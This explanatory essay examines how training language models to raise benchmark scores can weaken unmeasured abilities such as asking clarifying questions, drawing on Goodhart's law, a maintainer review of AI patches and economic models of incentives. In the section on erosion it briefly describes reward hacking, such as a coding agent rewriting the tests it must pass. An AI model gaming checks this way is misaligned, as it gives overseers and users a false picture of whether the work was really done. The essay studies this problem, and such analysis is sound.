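# How optimising AI models for benchmarks can erode the abilities that benchmarks do not measure

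## Benchmarks, Goodhart's law and the stages of training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to compare models. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage and are then trained further to work as assistants and coding agents. Developers look at benchmark scores when they choose training data, adjust a training run or decide whether a model is ready for release. But a score measures only part of what makes a model useful, so work that raises scores may weaken abilities that no score measures, such as judging what a situation calls for, admitting ignorance or writing readably.

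To turn a model's behaviour into a number, someone writes the tasks and defines success, the model answers, a scorer applies the definition, and someone averages the results. The scorer can be very simple. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program compares the model's final number with the right one. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problem reports from software projects, the model edits the code and the scorer runs the project's tests. An agent may spend dozens of turns reading files, trying things and undoing mistakes, but the scorer records only a 1 or a 0, so a clean repair and a baffling one get the same mark if both pass.

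The coverage of a set of tests is the share of important qualities that it measures, and adding one score can greatly change how models compare. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six language models that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with their data and code. On a test of factual knowledge, the largest of them scored 23.0 for accuracy, against 45.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but 74.7 for not making answers up, against Terra's 10.2. Someone who mainly wanted a model that admits ignorance would choose the K2 model, but would choose Terra if they saw only the accuracy scores.

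Benchmark scores also matter in business and regulation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmark practice, and sorts their complaints into nine groups. Companies use scores to attract customers and investors, and the review repeats an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Yet benchmarks can miss the tasks people most want help with. One study in the review compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed, and found none for the tasks they requested most urgently. The review gives a good overview of the criticisms but is weak evidence of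 how common the faults are, because the reviewers found papers by following citations from one well-known critical paper and by default excluded those that only introduce or apply a benchmark.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to try to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the measures the banks had chosen as targets had broken down most severely. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference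 to what became Goodhart's law.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry that a blog on central banking reposted, Goodhart calls his remark "a humorous, throwaway line" and says that he based it on limited observation. He also points out that an authority that has set a target wants to show that it has met the target, so it may tolerate manipulation that it notices. This point applies well to AI developers.

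Writing about social programmes in a 1976 paper that a journal later reprinted, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) argued that giving a quantitative indicator more weight in social decisions has two effects. People push harder to corrupt the indicator, and its use becomes more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. His clearest example of the first effect comes from Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific test items.

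The same paper's example of an employment office illustrates the second claim better. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff gave quick, ineffective interviews. When managers counted placements instead, staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. The placement count could be accurate even as the service got worse. Economists have since worked out formally how paying for one task draws effort away from another. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that the trouble began when the scores became the goal.

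The wording of Goodhart's law that most people know comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was writing about the "audit explosion" in British universities, whose teaching, research and administration had come under national scrutiny. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", she wrote, crediting Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before. She gave the example of degree classes. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the second-highest class, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

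Goodhart's law covers several distinct mechanisms of failure, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They describe the general condition as optimising a metric until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which are very different outcomes. Campbell's clerks had careers to protect, but a language model can go wrong without any such motive, because training adjusts its internal numbers towards whatever objective the developers wrote down. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls that objective "only a proxy for the developer's true intent". A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they actually want.

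### How a model is made, and who reads which score

Developers build a model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The order varies somewhat from team to team.

In pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Engineers monitor its prediction error during the run. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the sum over the text of $\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. This objective doesn't include benchmarks, but they influence pretraining through the choice of data. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, chose its mixture of web text, code, mathematics and other sources based on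 the benchmark scores it predicted for a full-size run.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses more selective data. The mixtures in *ReMiT* (2026), for example, blend general web text with code, mathematics and scientific reasoning. The *K2-Horizon* team put its largest model through four rounds of mid-training and measured it on ten metrics after each. Three cover general knowledge and reasoning, three cover mathematics and science, one covers coding, and three are different scores from a single test of whether the model follows explicit instructions. A program can score all ten. Between the first round and the fourth, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 70.7 to 84.9, while the score on GSM8K fell from 95.7 to 95.1. If the model had become worse at noticing ambiguous requests, probably none of the ten metrics would have shown it.

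Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example requests and responses, making each response more probable given its request. Many teams do this straight after mid-training. The *K2-Horizon* team left it until the end for its largest model, after evaluating the model and choosing examples to address the gaps it found, such as unfamiliar formats for agents. The people who write or generate the examples do so while reading benchmark results, so they are unlikely to produce any for a gap that nobody tests for.

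Preference training uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the developers train the language model to score highly on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The post-training team checks the reward model's scores during training and the language model's win rates in head-to-head comparisons afterwards.

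Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to check the model's output, and rewards outputs that pass. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats the recipe of the open model OLMo 2, uses programs that check answers to mathematics problems and whether responses meet constraints on how to answer. A response that does not end properly gets no reward, and a penalty keeps the model close to the version that entered the stage. Other recipes drop that penalty, including the one in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). That paper draws its prompts from 14 checkable environments and keeps only those on which some attempts passed and others failed. It then measures the results on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal.

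Developers then modify the model to make it cheaper to run. Compression usually means storing the model's numbers at lower precision, which saves memory and time but makes the model somewhat less faithful to the original. The largest *K2-Horizon* model takes up 758 GB uncompressed, and the team released 23 compressed builds across the six model sizes. Deployment engineers typically test a compressed build on a few benchmarks and ship it if the scores stay about the same.

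Finally, engineers can tune the harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let a model act as an agent. This can raise pass rates without any change to the model, and the choice of harness also affects what a test can reveal. Some harnesses run each command as a separate call, but Terminus-2, which *K2-Horizon* used for Terminal-Bench, keeps a live terminal open, where a command can hang and the agent has to recover. *K2-Horizon* reports that, at the end of mid-training, 12.9% of its largest model's attempts included five or more consecutive turns spent sending interrupt or exit commands. Reinforcement learning changed the form of these loops without making them rarer, and the final instruction tuning eliminated them. Over the same period the pass rate rose from 37.8% to 70.2%, but pass rates alone don't show which stage fixed which problem.

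### Erosion, neglect and suppression

Erosion occurs when optimising a model for measured abilities weakens an unmeasured one. People easily confuse it with three problems that concern the score itself.

Contamination occurs when test items leak into the training data and inflate the score. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces that dated from before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the later ones. A contaminated model is weaker than its score suggests, but it has not necessarily lost any ability. An October 2024 study of 30 models found that only nine came with a report of how much their training and test data overlapped.

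Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the scorer, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. The *K2-Horizon* team audited its successful Terminal-Bench attempts for reward hacking. A related kind of flaw can look harmless. In an example from the review by Eriksson and colleagues, an X-ray classifier seemed to be very good at detecting collapsed lungs, but it was detecting the chest drains that doctors had already inserted to treat them. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

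Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between models. On MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice exam, the largest *K2-Horizon* model and four competitors all scored between 89.5 and 92.8. Scores varied more on CritPt, a set of frontier physics problems, where the finished model and seven competitors ranged from 3.1 to 22.9. The 2.1 degree grade in Strathern's example is saturated in the same sense, since it no longer distinguishes between students, even though they may be excellent.

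A model can make a real gain on a benchmark and still get worse at something the benchmark does not measure. This can happen even without any of these problems, when the test items are secret, the scorer is sound and scores are far below the maximum.

Erosion also differs from two outcomes that look similar from outside. In neglect, an unmeasured ability improves more slowly than the measured ones but does not fall. In suppression, an ability remains in the model but no longer appears under ordinary prompting. In a hypothetical example, an assistant's coding score rises from 60 to 80 during training. Its developers also keep a held-out evaluation, a test they did not use for any training or design decision. It contains 100 ambiguous requests, each of which calls for a clarifying question. (Knowing when to ask is a form of contextual judgement, the ability to choose what fits a particular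 situation, which is itself hard to score.) The developers run the test once unchanged and once with a reminder to ask if anything is unclear, and count how many requests lead the assistant to ask in each run.

| | Before, plain | Before, with reminder | After, plain | After, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 70 | 76 | 55 | 58 |
| Suppression | 70 | 76 | 55 | 75 |
| Neglect | 70 | 76 | 72 | 78 |

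Developers who ran only the plain version would see the same drop, from 70 to 55, in the first two rows. They can establish suppression by showing that a better prompt or a few worked examples bring the ability back. A failed attempt at recovery is less conclusive, since a better prompt might exist. To establish erosion, they need evidence of the cause as well as the drop, for instance from a second copy of the starting model trained for just as long without the coding reward. A claim of neglect needs a common scale, perhaps the distance from a skilled person's performance on each test, because two points on one test and twenty on another are not directly comparable.

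All three need enough data. If we treat the two runs as independent, then with 100 requests the drop from 70 to 55 is a little over two standard errors, and the two-point rise could easily be noise. Published benchmarks often lack the information needed to judge this. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading benchmarks in which no more than ten included repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

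The *K2-Horizon* team found something close to erosion: extensive training on long agent tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops. The team responded by adding a brief round of preference training on pairs mined from the models' own looping outputs. Looping is easy to notice. It is harder to notice that an assistant has stopped asking clarifying questions, because it still produces a fluent answer to some version of the request.

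## Why contextual judgement is hard to score

A test of how well a model asks clarifying questions is much harder to write than a test of arithmetic. A GSM8K problem makes a good benchmark item for four reasons. The text contains everything needed to solve it. Everyone who can do the arithmetic agrees on the answer. A program can check the answer at almost no cost, which matters to a team that scores thousands of outputs after every training run. The result is also repeatable, so another team can later give the same problem to a different model and compare the scores.

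Contextual judgement is often hard to score because the deciding fact may be outside the prompt, in somebody's memory or another department's files. Several responses may be acceptable, and experienced people may disagree about which is best. The consequences can take months to appear, so anyone who grades the response today is partly guessing. When the model should hold back or ask a question, there may be no finished work to grade, and what it should do next depends on the reply.

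### A bug report that calls for a question

Suppose a shop in New York asks a coding agent to fix its sales report, because in winter any order after 7 pm appears under the next day. This happens because a function shared by several parts of the program takes the date from Greenwich time, which is five hours ahead. The agent can convert the time inside the sales report, which takes one line, or correct the shared function, which looks tidier.

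But the monthly tax export uses the shared function too. Under the old code, an order at 8 pm on 31 January counts towards February. If the agent corrects the function, that order moves to January, and anyone who reruns January's export will get a total that doesn't match the return the shop has already filed. That could be a serious problem or a long-overdue correction. The shop's accountant would know which, but the agent can't tell from the code. So the best response is probably to make the one-line change, point out that the tax export has the same fault, and ask whether it should change too and from which month.

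Suppose the benchmark's tests check that late orders appear under the right day in the sales report. The program's older tests for the tax export use only midday orders, so they pass either way.

| Response | Test suite | What a colleague would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one line in the report and asks about the export | Pass | The report is right, the filed figures still match, and the accountant knows there is a decision to make |
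| Corrects the shared function and asks nothing | Pass | The report is right, but past tax totals have changed and nobody knows |
| Explains the cause and asks before changing anything | Fail | The report stays wrong for another day, but nothing else has changed |

If the first response had left out the question, it would still have passed. More tests would help only up to a point. A test that checks that January's export stays the same would penalise the right fix for a shop that wanted its export corrected. Alternatively, the prompt could tell the agent to leave the export alone. The item would then be fair, cheap to run and repeatable, but it would measure whether the agent follows instructions.

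Benchmark prompts often specify what an agent would otherwise have to infer from context. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to show how far this can go. The prompt gives the exact name under which the new software must load, the edge cases it must handle, the features the agent can skip and the required speed, which is 5,000 times that of an existing library. Cognition considers this a great way to isolate a model's intelligence, but it leaves the agent nothing to infer about what the user wants.

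Some benchmarks do test clarifying questions, even though a conversation can branch at every reply. *SWE-Clar* (2026) handles this with a second AI agent, which plays a client who knows the full requirements, and a third, which reviews each of the client's replies before the coding agent sees it. However, the coding agent's instructions require it to clarify critical details, and the system prompt in *ClarEval* (2026) likewise instructs the agent to ask whenever a request is ambiguous. Like the runs "with reminder" in the earlier example of 100 ambiguous requests, these tests can show whether a model asks good questions when told to, but a model that had stopped asking unprompted might still do well.

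Counting the questions a model asks wouldn't solve this, because unnecessary questions waste the user's time. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. Another method samples several programs and asks about differences in their behaviour, but many of its questions are unnecessary.

### What maintainers reject

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has most directly measured the gap between passing a test suite and satisfying a colleague. In March 2026 it published a study of patches, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. Most of the patches had already passed the benchmark's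 tests. Five models wrote them, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%, so maintainers did not firmly agree even on finished work in their own projects. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted rate was on average 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after adjusting, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

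The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, though some rejections had no recorded category. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. "Breaks other code" meant that a patch broke something elsewhere in the project, and "core functionality" meant that it had bugs or didn't resolve the issue. Of these categories, code quality is the closest to contextual judgement. Better tests could have caught a patch that passed without fixing the bug, so that kind of rejection mostly reflects weak tests. Only part of the 24 points therefore reflects qualities that are hard to score.

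METR does not infer that the agents have a fixed limit of ability. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers worked without the projects' automatic checks, on old issues whose human fixes they might have recognised. METR also favoured the agents in some ways, by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The human baseline of 68% is uncertain too, because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 13 points either side, which METR's error bars leave out.

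It is unclear whether the gap widened over time. Across all the models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap appeared to narrow.

Quality also didn't consistently fall as scores rose from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acceptance rose a lot, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and still had faults in core functionality. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. METR compared two ways of grading the same patches, which establishes a gap in measurement. To show that training had caused a loss, it would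 have had to compare a model before and after the training.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects even a tenfold gap of this kind to close quickly because he thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months.

Later studies of 2026 models still find a gap, though they mostly use criteria written in advance rather than asking maintainers to review each patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. On tests alone, each of the eight models would have passed 60–80% of these tasks. They scored far lower once graders also checked things like whether the code was easy to maintain and whether the agent had cleared away leftovers.

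*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects spelled out what they would require before merging a change. In one task, the agent had to write a helper for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The result looks the same on the screen as if it had used the helper for every line. But if somebody later changes the helper to send warnings elsewhere, each of these warnings will be split in two, so the solution fails the maintainers' criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

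The second version, from October 2026, puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. Eight models had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version. On this one, they ranged from 17.7% for Kimi K3 to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Models that score similarly on one set of tasks can therefore differ a lot on another, although the new tasks are also larger, which may explain some of the spread.

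Evidence from ordinary use takes longer to arrive. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 changes by AI agents that had been merged into popular open-source projects, and 5,044 human changes to the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. Agents made 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes, so the extra work did not fall mainly on people. People may give agents different kinds of work from their own, so the ratio is only a rough sign of worse judgement. But all of these changes had satisfied whoever merged them, and a benchmark that scored them that day would have missed the later fixes.

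### Faults in the tests themselves

Part of the difference between test scores and useful work comes from mistakes in the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the coding ability of leading models, because of design faults and contamination, and encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But SWE-Bench Pro had faults too, and in July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

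An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its software project, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

There were four kinds of fault. Some tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject working solutions. Some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. Other prompts steer the model towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

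The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By either count, at most about 77% of the tasks are sound or have lenient tests, so the best model must also have passed some with a strict test or an incomplete or misleading prompt. It may have followed common practice and happened to match the hidden requirement, or it may have seen the original fix during training. Those passes are poor evidence that it understood what the user wanted.

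More careful benchmark design can remove most of these faults. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, compares SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, whose makers wrote its tasks and checks from scratch. An independent judge disputed the grade in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro but only 1.4% on DeepSWE. The review also reports that developers cite DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench more than any other coding benchmarks at the leading model launches of 2026, so they have moved towards sounder tests.

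Sounder tests do not necessarily cover more of what matters, though. OpenAI is right to treat an unstated requirement as a fault when a hidden test enforces it. But people often leave things out of their requests, and a good colleague notices and asks. If a benchmark builder fixes the fault by adding the requirement to the prompt, the test becomes fairer but requires less judgement, as in the tax export example.

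### Abilities without a benchmark

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on using AI to support patients, argues that people take an ability less seriously when it is hard to measure. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, he describes talking to a journalist about GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The journalist speculated that people considered the model's greater emotional sensitivity less important because no standard benchmark could assess it. But in Reiter's experience, language models repeatedly produce texts that upset patients, and colleagues were telling him that GPT-4.5 did significantly better in some applications for patients. He had also been trying, without success, to get support for building benchmarks of emotional sensitivity. He calls the logic circular because low interest in such benchmarks leads people to regard the ability as less important, which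 further reduces interest in building them.

His evidence is a conversation with someone he suspected of exaggerating and his own trouble finding support, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Eriksson and colleagues' finding that no medical benchmarks covered the tasks clinicians requested most urgently is consistent with his claim. So is Reiter's example of HELM Capabilities, a set of tests from Stanford meant to cover diverse abilities. It included two tests that Reiter thinks measure much the same thing, and none of applied work such as software development.

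If Reiter is right, developers will most likely neglect contextual judgement and put their effort elsewhere. Progress is still possible without a standard benchmark, since GPT-4.5 became more emotionally sensitive without one. This neglect can also end. Software companies have now paid for expensive tests of judgement in coding, where customers notice failures and a bad change can cost a lot of money. A hospital that wants kinder letters to its patients may have to wait longer for an equivalent test.

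### Rubrics and model graders

These newer tests rely on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular task. A person or another AI model marks a response against each criterion. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to test whether coding agents can act like senior engineers. Experienced engineers wrote 60 deliberately incomplete requests, each with a hidden rubric. An AI grader reads what the agent did and what it told the user, runs the code, and treats test results as only one piece of evidence. An attempt passes if it meets all of the most serious criteria. Of the 374 such criteria in the benchmark, 54% concern something other than whether the code works.

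Such a rubric can give credit for restraint. In one task, the user of a charitable giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and 267 tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the model had come across the code that did it. The rubric rewards an agent that points out the existing feature and asks what the user needs. Another task is to correct a one-line typo in a file that controls a company's servers, but applying the correction could replace the load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The rubric checks whether the agent warns the user about this.

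Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts on this benchmark, compared with 32.2% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that judgement of this kind can improve from one release to the next, although a model could still get worse at some part of it while its total score rises. The pass rates are a poor measure of performance on everyday work, because the engineers built each task around something that a leading model had got wrong.

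The method works because each task's author knows the software and has already exercised the judgement. The author knew about the existing donation feature, or the load balancer, and gave the grader notes on what to look for. That takes a long time, and the maintainers who wrote tasks for FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each. The rubric is also limited to problems that its author foresaw or found in earlier attempts. In *sudo L7*, nobody replies to the agent, so it can ask a question only in its final report. The grader can mark the question, but can't see whether the agent would have made good use of the answer.

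Model graders apply such criteria fairly well. Heiner and colleagues compared three graders with software engineers on 293 verdicts about whether an attempt met a criterion. Each grader agreed with the main engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, and a second engineer agreed on 85%. However, the verdicts came from only five tasks, and the engineers saw the graders' verdict beforehand whenever all three graders agreed, which may have raised the figures. When choosing the better of two whole attempts, the second engineer agreed with the main engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, and the three graders agreed with the main engineer on 14, 13 and 9. With so few pairs, even the lowest of these figures is very uncertain.

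Even when graders agree on whether a response meets a criterion, the criteria may not capture what experts value, and experts often don't explain their judgements. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined contributions that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. The maintainers usually gave no reason. When they did, it could be as concrete as a failed build or as vague as "looks AI to me". These decisions would therefore give someone writing a rubric little information about which criteria to include.

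*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested rubrics against direct comparisons in law. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions on how deep, precise and nuanced to be. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the responses with expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two. For each task, the researchers measured how closely the resulting order matched the intended one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Comparisons also took less than half the time.

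The difference between rubrics and comparisons is less dramatic for individual judgements. Lawyers who compared two responses chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The better responses also tended to be longer. After testing pairs in which the researchers reversed which response was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without it, lawyers would have chosen the higher-level response roughly 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubrics. Length may be part of the quality of legal work, since a thorough answer covers more, but it may also sway people who are choosing quickly. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from those the researchers varied. So the study gives good reason to doubt that a rubric captures overall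 quality, but it doesn't show that comparisons do so reliably.

Model graders do worse when the criterion is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five models and three people judge the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, agreement between the models and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but on two more subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66% as high.

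*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that making a rubric clearer without using human labels led model graders to agree more with one another but no more with people. A team that checks its graders only against one another could therefore see agreement rise without the scores better reflecting what people value. Having a model write the rubric is also risky. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that a sufficiently poor rubric can do more harm than having none. Teams still need people to label examples, especially for the subjective qualities on which model graders are weakest.

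## Why optimising a partial measure can weaken everything else

Training for tests can weaken an ability that no test covers, though it might also leave it unchanged. For example, an agent could get worse at asking about tax exports as it gets better at fixing sales reports. This can happen in three ways, and the bug report from the New York shop illustrates all of them.

In competition, the measured and unmeasured qualities use the same limited resource. If the agent has 30 turns to finish the job, each turn it uses to read the tax export's code leaves one fewer for getting the tests to pass.

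In drift, the quality does not affect the score, so training does nothing to preserve it as the model changes. The agent that made the one-line fix and asked about the export passed the same tests as the agent that changed the shared function and asked nothing, so training on those tests would not favour either habit.

Penalty occurs when good behaviour lowers the score. The agent that failed had explained the cause and asked before changing anything, so training on the same tests would make that behaviour rarer.

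### Paying for the tasks that someone can measure

Economists first worked out the theory of how tasks compete for effort with human workers in mind. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

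In the model, an employer benefits from a worker's effort on several tasks but sees only noisy signals of that effort. With two tasks, the worker chooses efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximise pay minus a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. A worker who does some of both tasks will raise effort on each until its marginal cost equals the rate of pay for that task, $\alpha_i = \partial C / \partial t_i$.

Now suppose that the cost depends only on total attention, $t_1 + t_2$. An extra hour is then equally hard for the worker on either task, so the worker will do both only if both pay the same rate. The employer can't pay by results for a task that nobody can measure, so that rate is zero. To get any of the unmeasured task done, the employer has to stop paying by results for the measured one too.

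Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure the builder's punctuality but not their courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract is a fixed wage. This may be why contracts for home renovation rarely pay extra for punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers find it easier to specify and monitor quality.

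Tasks don't always compete, though. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, the best rate of pay for the first is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

as long as the worker does some of both. Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more of each task, $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the second task's own marginal cost rises. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the employer should pay less for the measured task than it is worth. If $C_{12}$ is negative, they are complements. Paying for one then draws out more of the other, so the employer should pay more.

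### The same argument for an AI model

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system's reward to writing a contract that can't cover every situation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turns this comparison into a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

An output has $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers only the first $K$. Quality $i$ has a value $w_i$ to the people the model serves. Effort $e_i$ produces an amount $g_i(e_i)$ of it, with diminishing returns, and total effort can't exceed a budget $B$. The model behaves as if it maximised $\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, g_i(e_i)$. The effective weight $\tilde{w}_i$ is $(1-\lambda) w_i + \lambda r_i$ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and only $(1-\lambda) w_i$ for any other.

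The evaluation gives quality $i$ a weight of $r_i$. It determines a share $\lambda$ of behaviour, and what people value determines the rest.

At the best allocation, a little more effort adds the same amount to the total whichever quality it goes to, since otherwise moving some effort between qualities would raise the total. The first-order condition is therefore $\tilde{w}_i\, g_i'(e_i) = \mu$ for every quality, where $\mu$ is a constant. The ideal allocation meets the same condition with the true weights $w_i$ in place of $\tilde{w}_i$.

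Going from true to effective weights multiplies the weight of every uncovered quality by $1-\lambda$ and the weight of every covered quality by something larger. If an uncovered quality got more effort than in the ideal allocation, its marginal return would be lower because of diminishing returns, and the condition would require a lower $\mu$. With $\mu$ that low, every other quality would need more effort too, and the total would exceed the budget, which is impossible. So an uncovered quality never gets more than its ideal share, and it gets strictly less if every quality gets some effort in both allocations.

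Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, but it can happen even when the scorer has no flaw in how it measures the qualities it covers. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools.

Suppose people value two qualities equally, such as passing tests and asking good questions, so both true weights are 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, and the effort budget is 1. Splitting the effort evenly is ideal and gives $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ of each quality.

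Now let the evaluation give a weight of 1 to passing tests and none to asking questions, and let it drive 0.8 of behaviour. The effective weights are $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1$ for passing tests and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ for asking questions. The marginal return on $\sqrt{e}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{e})$, so the first-order condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{e_1}} = \frac{0.2}{2\sqrt{e_2}}$$

So $e_2 = 0.04\, e_1$, and about 96% of the effort goes into passing tests. The measured quality rises from 0.71 to 0.98, and the unmeasured one falls from 0.71 to 0.20. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

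| Share driven by evaluation ($\lambda$) | Budget | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 1.66 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 3.54 | 0.71 | 4.24 |

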